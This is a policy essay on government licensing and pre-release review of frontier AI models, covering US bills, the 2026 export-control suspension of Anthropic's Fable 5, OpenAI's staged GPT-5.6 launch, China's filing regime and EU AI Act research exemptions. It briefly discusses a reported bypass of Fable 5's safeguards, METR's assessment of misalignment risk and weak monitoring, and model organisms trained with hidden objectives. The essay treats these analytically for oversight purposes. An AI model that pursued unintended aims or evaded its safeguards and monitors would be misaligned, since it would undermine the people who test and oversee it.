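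Under the American AI Security Act, developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make a chemical, biological or radiological weapon. It would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Gottheimer thinks outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

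Under this bill, a developer would generally have to implement the NSA's recommendations before deployment. That could work well if the agency asked for a better filter on questions about pathogens. But if the agency could also recommend that the developer not release the model, that would amount to refusing a licence. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model.

The designs put the decision in different hands, and only some of them require the model to meet a standard:

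| Design | Who examines the model | What allows release | Time limit | If officials do not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | New independent commission | Licences for training and applications; a safety case | None stated | No licence, except for applications that qualify for automatic approval |
| *Certified Safe* | Board at a new agency | Evidence that the model meets every listed requirement | Timetable agreed for each project | No release |
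| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | The developer's cooperation | None | Release is lawful if the developer has cooperated |
| Romney bill | Commerce Department office | No finding of insufficiently mitigated risk | 90 days | Release is lawful |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The developer implements the recommendations | 30 days, plus 30 | Release is lawful |

*Certified Safe* proposes the most demanding standard. Officials would write a model's list of requirements while it was still in training, with the kind of precision found in aviation rules. A twin-engined airliner that has climbed to 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2%, and its emergency lights must work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. When a design has unusual features, the Federal Aviation Administration adds special conditions. The Airbus A380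 had 32 of them.

An AI authority could do something similar. For example, if checkpoints showed that the model could browse the web by itself, officials could add a requirement that it reliably obey the files listing which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. A requirement like "does not help terrorists" is much harder to make as exact as the climb gradient. *Certified Safe* suggests starting with broad principles and making them more specific as officials gain experience.

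### Changing an approved model

The American AI Security Act would require a review before a substantially modified model is deployed. ControlAI would use its application licence for this, and the applicant would have to declare the purposes and industries it wanted to use the model for.

A developer that substantially modified its model every month would have a 30-day review under way almost all year. Developers would try to describe their changes as minor, or save them up for one large update. Waiting would be harmless for new features, but it would be dangerous to delay repairs, so if somebody discovered a way around the model's safeguards, the developer should be able to fix it that day and notify the authority afterwards.

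Officials could also ask for less the second time, since they would already have the original results. The developer could explain what had changed and repeat the tests most likely to come out differently. It would still need to run a few of the others, because fine-tuning a model for one purpose can affect its behaviour on other tasks.

### A review on the 2026 calendar

*Certified Safe* estimated in 2024 that developers released a new generation of models every one to two years. By 2026, a leading developer's important releases could come within weeks of each other. Anthropic published the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced the company's next release on 9 November.

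| Length of review | Submission date needed for release on 9 November | Release date if submitted on 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 October | 9 December |
| 60 days | 10 September | 8 January 2027 |
| 90 days | 11 August | 7 February 2027 |

The 90-day row matches the Romney bill and an early draft of President Trump's June 2026 executive order. The draft would have given officials up to 90 days' access to some models before public release. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the final order cut this to 30 days and left the arrangement voluntary.

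A 30-day review would fit between Anthropic's September and November releases if the newer model was ready a month before its release. A full 60-day review would have required Anthropic to submit that model in the same month that it published the Opus 5.5 system card, and then either stop changing it or risk officials testing a version it no longer planned to sell. To save time, *Certified Safe* proposes planning the tests during training so that they could start as soon as the model was finished.

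Fable and Mythos complicate the review because they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is generally available, while Mythos is for approved organisations working in those fields. Officials would have to test what the model can do without the safeguards, then check how well Fable's safeguards hold and how carefully Anthropic chooses Mythos customers. They would presumably have to do all of this within the same 30 or 60 days.

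The authority's workload also depends on how many developers apply. If six companies each submitted a model every two months, officials would receive 36 applications a year. If each review took 60 days, about six would be under way at any time, or 12 if each company submitted a model every month. The Romney bill would have let its office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil service rules. Twelve simultaneous reviews would leave about four of these recruits for each model, even if they did nothing else.

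Waiting has drawbacks for the public as well as for the developer. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help a hospital fix its systems, and a two-month delay leaves those flaws open for longer. But officials could use the same period to give defenders a head start. In his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026), Rep. Josh Gottheimer said the voluntary approach "lacks real teeth". He argued that developers of dangerous models should have to share them with operators of critical infrastructure, as well as with the government, before release.

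### What the tests can prove

Even after a long review, officials may think a model is probably safe but be unable to confirm it. On 20 October 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

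Both judgements can be correct, as a made-up example shows. Suppose one in ten of the models developers submit is dangerous, and an authority's tests catch 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fail 5% of the safe ones. Out of 200 models, 20 are dangerous, and four of those pass, along with 171 of the 180 safe models. A model that passes therefore has a 4 in 175 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.3%.

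If the tests instead catch only 20% of the dangerous models, 16 of the 20 pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous rises to 16 in 187, or about 8.6%. The developer would receive the same pass in either case. To interpret a pass, officials need to know how often their tests miss a dangerous model, and few dangerous models are available to check them on. Officials can plant a fault in a model and see whether the testers find it, but a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

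METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This supports the broad access that the Hawley-Blumenthal bill and the American AI Security Act would give to officials. An authority that relied on published reports, or on results the developer chose to submit, could be too reassured.

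A developer can organise such uncertain evidence in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain must produce them. The developer breaks its main claim into smaller ones and supplies evidence for each, so a reviewer can see where the argument is weak. For an AI model, the developer might argue that the model cannot cause a given harm, that precautions would stop the model from causing it, or that the model would not try to cause it.

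METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. A safety case that rests on limited capabilities can go out of date as soon as someone gives the model better tools. An authority that approves a model on this basis should set a date for retesting it, or require a new safety case once the model's capabilities pass a stated level.

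ControlAI wants to ban developers from building or deploying AI systems without a robust safety case. Its published wording accidentally reverses this by forbidding systems unless such a case "cannot be made". The demand is reasonable, but its effect depends largely on how strong a case the authority expects.

### Who has to prove what

On METR's findings, whether a release could be stopped would depend on who had the burden of proof. If officials had to show that the risk was high, as under the Romney bill, METR's best guess would not have been enough for them to stop it. Anthropic's report would have failed under a rule that required the developer to rule the risk out. Since the evidence is the same in both cases, the legislature would in effect be making the decision when it chose the rule.

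There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer. It has the weights, the training records and the engineers who know the model, and it can improve a weak case by adding safeguards or limiting who gets access. Officials who had to prove danger within 60 days would depend on their opponent for much of the evidence. They would also be most likely to fail when the danger was unfamiliar and nobody had yet built a good test for it.

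The main objection is that no developer can prove that a general-purpose model will never cause a catastrophe. If the authority insisted on such proof, it would have to refuse every capable model. In practice it would probably accept weaker evidence without specifying how much was enough, which would let officials favour one company over another. The Romney bill at least required officials to identify a risk and explain their decision.

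A workable rule would require narrower proof. For each danger named in the law, the developer would have to show that competent testers had looked for it with enough time, access and computing power to have a good chance of finding it. The developer would also have to show that its safeguards had withstood a serious attempt to break them. The authority could accept more uncertainty if the developer kept the weights on its own machines and could withdraw the model than if it released the weights openly. Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to improve its detection methods before relying on how little they had found.

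### When officials miss the deadline

Under the American AI Security Act, an application counts as granted if the authority doesn't decide in time, a rule known as deemed approval. This stops officials from blocking a model by never answering. Without a decision, a developer has nothing to appeal, and the delay may do as much commercial damage as a refusal. A deadline also lets a company plan its release and pushes officials to test for the worst dangers first.

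Under the 1938 American drug law, a company could begin selling a new drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up thalidomide partly by finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. A safety law should not depend on a reviewer finding a way around its deadline, and an official could use the same method to hurt a company. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA 180 days and required it to approve a drug before the drug could be sold.

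Deemed approval is also most likely to let through the models that most need attention. Officials can finish a routine review on time, but a review takes longer when the test results are strange or the developer answers questions slowly. Reviews could also run late if several companies submitted models in the same week. A government that disliked the licensing law could cut the authority's staff until it missed most of its deadlines, which would turn the licence into a duty to notify without a vote in Congress.

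Some of this is easy to fix. The clock could stop while the authority waited for information from the developer, and a court could decide whether officials needed it. The law could also limit what a developer may do if the authority misses its deadline. As with the FDA's 30-day rule for drug trials, a developer that heard nothing could make a small start but not a full launch. It could open its model to a few thousand customers through its own service while officials finished the review. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to wait for a decision, and could ask a court to order one if the authority took too long.

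## Governments that have approved models one at a time

Congress has passed none of these bills, but in the summer of 2026 the US government decided who could use two companies' newest models. It required an export licence for Anthropic's model and asked OpenAI to hold back a launch. China has required approval for public AI services since August 2023, and for two weeks in 2024 India asked for something similar.

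### The voluntary review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review. A developer could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model, ask whether it counted as a "covered frontier model", and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

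The order's disclaimer of any licensing requirement limits only section 3, which sets up the review. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, so an official who found a licensing power in an older statute could still use it.

In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) listed ways the review could fall short. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Lawyers had warned of the opposite problem in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), which said the review periods and the list of trusted partners could come to feel mandatory to companies.

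### The letter of 12 June

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the predecessors of the models it released in November. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that it needs an export licence for specified items. Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement applied to foreigners living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees.

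Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, although Lutnick had not forbidden it to serve Americans. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, the company had about 90 minutes to comply. The shutdown seems to have taken longer. The software developer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and his log shows the last reply at 9:57 pm (Willison 2026).

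The order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. People involved disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Fox Business, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

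Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a much smaller problem. It said the method was essentially to ask the model to read some software and fix its flaws, and that a demonstration had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reproduced the results with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8, according to Spencer Fane, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

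If Anthropic's tests were sound, turning off Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model. But sound tests would not settle whether Anthropic should have paused while officials checked. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had seen something worse than the demonstration Anthropic described.

US officials had also helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Their review gave Anthropic no legal protection, although a developer might expect such a review to protect it from a sudden reversal, at least until somebody found a new danger.

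### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick claimed. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service in a country such as China or Russia.

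Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce often sends is-informed letters like this one to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular Chinese customers. Section 4817 gives such letters as an example of an interim control. But lawyers thought this use of one was new in several ways.

One difficulty is identifying what Anthropic was exporting. Commerce had previously treated a model's weights or source code as the item to control, but here it seemed to be controlling the model itself. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

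A second difficulty is that the customers received only answers, while the weights stayed on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. This suggests that the department did not already have that power.

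The order also applied worldwide, whereas the rule on military intelligence covers a short list of countries. Anthropic needed a licence to serve a Canadian accountant, for example.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's authority "plausible", though he wrote before its legal grounds became public. He separated three things the government might be controlling. Export law fits the weights best, but a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, perhaps including the researchers needed to fix the problem. Some of the model's answers, such as working attack code, might also count as technology. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify, and would need evidence that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers. The 12 June order took this broadest approach, though the evidence for it looks narrow from the public record.

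On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick 12 questions. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. It also asks whether other models have the same capability, what would persuade the department to lift the requirement, and who would decide.

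### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that had built litigation software on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The order covered foreigners, including the company's employees in Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company asked the court to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Act.

This case was hard to bring because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary rules on judicial review. Legion therefore had to show something closer to a clear breach of the statute or the Constitution. Against another agency, it might have argued only that the decision was unreasonable or poorly explained.

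Legion dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Legion's lawyer as saying the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge has rejected Commerce's broad reading of the law, so Commerce can still rely on it.

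### How the licence requirement ended

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that they had made "significant progress" and that certain partners could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. It named the partners in an annex and covered foreign employees of both the partners and Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

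Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for its current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

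This looks much like a conditional licence, except that nobody outside the talks knows the full conditions. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. He did not define either event or promise the company a hearing first. When he announced the decision, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

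### OpenAI's delayed launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science and technology, asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that no US administration had previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

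OpenAI agreed, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, announced a limited preview and stated that the company had shared the participants' names with the government. In OpenAI's own tests, the model could find bugs in Chrome and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack unaided. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step and the best route to a wider release.

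According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Altman told his staff that the administration would approve customers case by case. The criteria were unclear. Fortune reported that Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks that followed. On 7 July a source confirmed that OpenAI had the "green light", as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) put it. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, after a restricted preview of 13 days.

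### Voluntary review or licence

The administration completed its framework in early August and did not publish it. On 9 September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the president to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

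In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest argument that all this amounts to licensing. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to limit its own launch two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may even have been legitimate. He objects that Congress never authorised this system, that it operates in secret, and that a president could misuse it.

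The administration says the review is voluntary, and the wording of the executive order supports this. OpenAI also described its limited launch as something it had agreed to. Sacks described the export order as a reluctant last resort against one company that had refused a reasonable request. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models.

The government legally required a licence for Fable and Mythos. Lutnick named the models, demanded an application before foreigners could use them and threatened penalties. The licence was for export rather than release, but the effect was the same. OpenAI, by contrast, could lawfully have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, although it would have risked Commerce sending it the same kind of letter that evening.

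"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the pressure on a developer that receives a request, but it implies more of a system than the public evidence shows. A licensing system has a standard that applies to every company, whereas the government had a voluntary review and one export power, which it had used against one developer. The best evidence against Conner would be a company that declined a request, released its model and suffered no consequences. The nearest case is Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said that, before the export order, the government had tried and failed to get the company to pause.

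The government has since added company-level commitments through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed with President Trump on 29 September (the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI). Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against. These commitments are also voluntary and, as reported, don't make the release of any particular model depend on an auditor's approval.

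### China's filing system

China's system is much closer to ordinary licensing. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since 15 August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials treat most public chatbots as such services. The rules do not cover research or internal use that involves no service to the public.

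The Chinese word for the procedure, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, which sounds like registration. In practice the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, tests the model and can withhold the filing number that the company needs for a lawful launch. The procedure generally runs as follows:

1. The company tests its own training data and the model's answers, or hires somebody to do it.
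2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and its terms of service.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and question the model themselves.
4. They pass the application to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews it again.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

A technical standard published in February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets unusually exact pass marks. Reviewers read at least 4,000 samples of the training data, and at least 98% must be acceptable. They also put at least 1,000 questions to the model, covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of those it should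 answer, which stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The first group of companies, including Baidu, received approval at the end of August 2023. By the CAC's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, or nearly five a week. The total reached 439 by the end of June 2025. A company that builds a product on a model already on the list can usually follow a lighter procedure with its local office, and another 105 products had done so by the end of 2024. This resembles ControlAI's proposal for quick approval of applications built on a licensed model.

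The CAC publishes no deadline for the review. Companies commonly wait several months, much longer than the 30 working days that China's older rules allow for an ordinary algorithm filing. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou had failed its first review without getting a clear explanation. Its staff asked other companies what might have gone wrong, adjusted the model and passed the second time. The process took months.

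China's figures show that a government can examine hundreds of models a year, but they are little evidence of whether it could review frontier models for catastrophic risks at that rate. The 31 risks include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial secrets, and, listed first, content that violates "core socialist values". An official can judge a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen Square in seconds, while experts may need weeks to find out whether a model can hack into a power company. The 90% pass mark also suits ordinary content better than catastrophic harm, because a model could pass even if it gave usable instructions for a weapon one time in ten.

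India tried to require permission much more abruptly. On 1 March 2024 its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to users in India. The advisory did not define either term or explain how to apply, and companies had 15 days to report on their compliance. Lawyers doubted that the ministry could create such a duty through an advisory, and start-up founders protested. Within days a minister said that the advisory applied only to large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced it, dropping the permission requirement and asking companies to label unreliable models instead.

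### Speed, notice, reasons and appeal

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Services in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Offline within hours; controls lifted after 18 days | General release after 13 days | Often several months |
| Notice to the company | About 90 minutes | A request shortly before launch | Published rules, known in advance |
| Reasons | None specific in the letter | Security concerns; no published criteria | Published pass marks, but not always a clear reason for failure |
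| Appeal | No independent one in the letters; very limited court review | No order to appeal against | None in the Measures themselves |

The informal American process was faster than the reviews under most proposed statutes would be. OpenAI had its answer in less than half the 30 days that the American AI Security Act would allow for a first review. But cabinet members were negotiating with it over one product. Officials could hardly give the same attention to 36 models a year, and a smaller developer might struggle to get a meeting.

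An authority needs to be able to act within hours if a released model turns out to be dangerous. The letter of 12 June shows that existing law allows this, at least until a court rules otherwise. The short notice made the order much broader in practice than on paper. With a few days to check nationalities, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans. Lutnick could also have ordered it to block requests about software flaws until it had fixed the filter, which would have dealt with the reported danger and let Legion's lawyers keep using the product.

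Security is a weak reason for keeping the details of a bypass from the company that has to fix it, though it may justify keeping them from the public. Anthropic said it had to work out for itself which report had led to the order. The Chinese company that had to ask its competitors why it had failed was in a similar position, even though it could read a published standard.

A right of appeal would have helped Anthropic only if someone could decide the appeal very quickly. Export rules let companies ask a senior Commerce official to reconsider many decisions, but the Commerce Secretary had signed this order himself. Legion went to court on the eleventh day, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A lawsuit on the usual timetable would have taken months. Conner wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and access to the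 courts. If such an order expired after, say, 14 days unless a judge with security clearance extended it, the government could still act on a Friday evening but would have to show the judge its evidence within two weeks to keep the order in force.

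## Research and testing exemptions in AI laws and bills

The US government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 just before or after their developers released them. By then a developer may have been using a model internally for months. METR reported in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), a legal commentary by Pistillo, a researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Whether a law covers this internal use before release depends largely on how it exempts research and testing.

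### Purpose, stage, institution or place

An exemption can depend on any of four things:

- It can depend on the purpose of the work. The European Union's AI Act exempts AI that somebody develops and uses only for scientific research.
- It can depend on the stage the model has reached. China's rules on generative AI do not apply until somebody offers a service to the public.
- It can depend on the institution. New York's law on frontier models exempts accredited colleges and universities when they are doing academic research.
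- It can depend on the place, usually a test under official supervision. The EU lets companies try out some AI systems on real people in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme run by a public authority.

Exemptions based on the type of institution are the easiest to check, because officials can look up whether a university is accredited. But the type of institution is a poor guide to the danger, since a university could run the same weights as a company. An exemption for everything before release is also easy to check, at least when the developer announces the release, but it covers a company that uses its model privately for years. Exemptions based on purpose are the hardest to check, because an engineer may run an experiment out of curiosity and put the result into a product later the same week.

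When the older licensing laws exempt research or testing, they usually replace the licence with another control, as with laboratory animals and drug trials, but most of the AI exemptions do not.

### Two exemptions in the EU AI Act

Scholars have studied the AI Act's research exemptions more closely than any others in AI law, and anyone drafting a licence would face many of the same problems, although the Act is not a licensing law. The developer of a general-purpose model doesn't need official approval to release it, but must document the model and, if it is among the most powerful, assess and reduce severe risks. Other duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. In most cases, the company that makes such a system checks for itself that the system meets the requirements.

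The Act begins to apply to an AI system when a developer "places it on the market" or "puts it into service", but its wording for general-purpose models mentions only placing on the market. A developer places a model or system on the market by first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A developer puts a system into service by supplying it to somebody for first use, or starting to use it itself, for the system's intended purpose.

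Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of ...", along with their output. The exemption therefore depends on both why a system was made and how it is used. A commercial chatbot that a chemist uses to plan experiments isn't exempt, because it wasn't developed only for research. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, confirms that the Act still covers any other AI system that may be used for research and development, according to the text given by the AI Act Explorer.

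Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The work doesn't have to be scientific, and the recital includes "product-oriented" research. A company can therefore build a commercial product under this exemption, but the product must comply with the Act once the company sells it or puts it into service.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Wernick and Meding (2026) explain in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that a company testing a high-risk system outside a laboratory or simulation must either use a sandbox or meet the Act's conditions for such tests, which include a written plan. Under Article 60, the national authority must approve the plan, but if it does not respond within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national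 law provides otherwise. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once for another six.

The AI Act's rules on real-world testing are the closest it comes to a per-system licence. A company generally needs official permission to try a high-risk hiring system on real applicants, but not to sell the finished system, which it can usually certify itself. The EU has postponed the main high-risk requirements to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026).

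### Telling science from product development

The AI Act doesn't define scientific research. Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's chemicals law (REACH), which also treats scientific research differently from product development. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and in quantities below one tonne a year. Product-oriented research is aimed at developing a product or improving its manufacture. Pistillo takes two tests from these definitions, the scale of the work and its purpose.

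Some AI research passes both. Researchers train "model organisms", models with a deliberate flaw such as a hidden objective, to see whether safety methods can find or remove it. Others study how a model computes its answers. OpenAI trained models similar to the long-outdated GPT-2, with most of their weights forced to zero, to make the calculations easier to follow. Google DeepMind helped build a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies. But work on making AI chips run more efficiently, or on training methods that repair weaknesses in a current product, would count as product development.

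Pistillo doubts that either test is enough by itself. A scientific project can be very large without being product development. One of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider had about 3,000 authors. Purpose is also uncertain, because a new learning method that began as pure research could become the basis of a company's next generation of models.

The comparison with chemicals is also weak because AI research has no equally good measure of quantity. A limit in tonnes, like Britain's 100-gram limit for explosives experiments, restricts how much of a substance could harm somebody. The obvious equivalent for AI is a limit on training compute, but fine-tuning that strips a very capable model of its safeguards might easily stay under that limit and still produce the developer's most dangerous model.

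### Whether a company's own use counts

A developer might give a finished model to its own engineers instead of customers. If this still counts as "research and development", the company can continue indefinitely without complying with the AI Act. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act covers most internal deployment, but accepts that the question is still open.

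The argument is quite strong for AI systems. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the developer's "own use" in the EU. It also applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority, with no exception for people who work for the developer. An engineer in Dublin using an internal coding assistant built in California could bring it under the Act. If the Dublin office used the assistant's output, the Act might apply even if the assistant ran only in California.

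However, bringing the system under the Act would achieve little by itself. The heaviest duties on systems apply to prohibited and high-risk uses, which don't normally include writing research code. The duties to assess and reduce catastrophic risks apply to powerful general-purpose models, so Apollo Research also has to show that internal use places the *model* on the market.

Pistillo reaches that conclusion in three steps:

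1. A company that uses a model internally usually builds it into a system, with an interface, access to files and permission to run programs.
2. The company puts that system into service when its staff start using it.
3. Recital 97 says that a developer's model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts the system into service.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models, is a practical example of the first step. Google has used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of Gemini itself.

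The third step is the weakest because recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding, and the same recital contains an exception. The duties on models do not apply if a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A company could say that its engineers used to write the code by hand, so the model is convenient but not essential. An official could reply that the code is used to train the next product, so the model is essential. Both readings are reasonable, but the second becomes stronger as the model does more of the work.

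Pistillo also argues more broadly that any use in a company's own business takes place "in the course of a commercial activity" and so places the model on the market. He admits that this stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and would leave little difference between the two legal terms. The three-step argument is better, but neither argument would cover a company that trained and used a model entirely outside the EU and kept the output there too.

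Another problem with Article 2(8) is that the exemption ends when use begins, and developers sometimes start using a model before they finish developing it. Anthropic wrote that it made several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 available for internal use and evaluation during late-stage training, and that more and more staff adopted them. On Apollo Research's reading, Anthropic's training was exempt, but using a snapshot for real work in the EU probably wasn't. A company that wanted to stay exempt could describe all of its staff as testers, which would be true in the sense that anyone who uses new software finds faults in it.

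### Loopholes for companies, traps for researchers

The legal scholar Liane Colonna warned in 2023, while the AI Act was still a proposal, that the research exemption could become a mechanism for "regulatory arbitrage", which means arranging one's affairs to fall under the mildest available rule. Universities, companies and public bodies now often do research together. A company could develop its model through such a partnership, call the work science, and use the exemption to avoid duties it would otherwise have.

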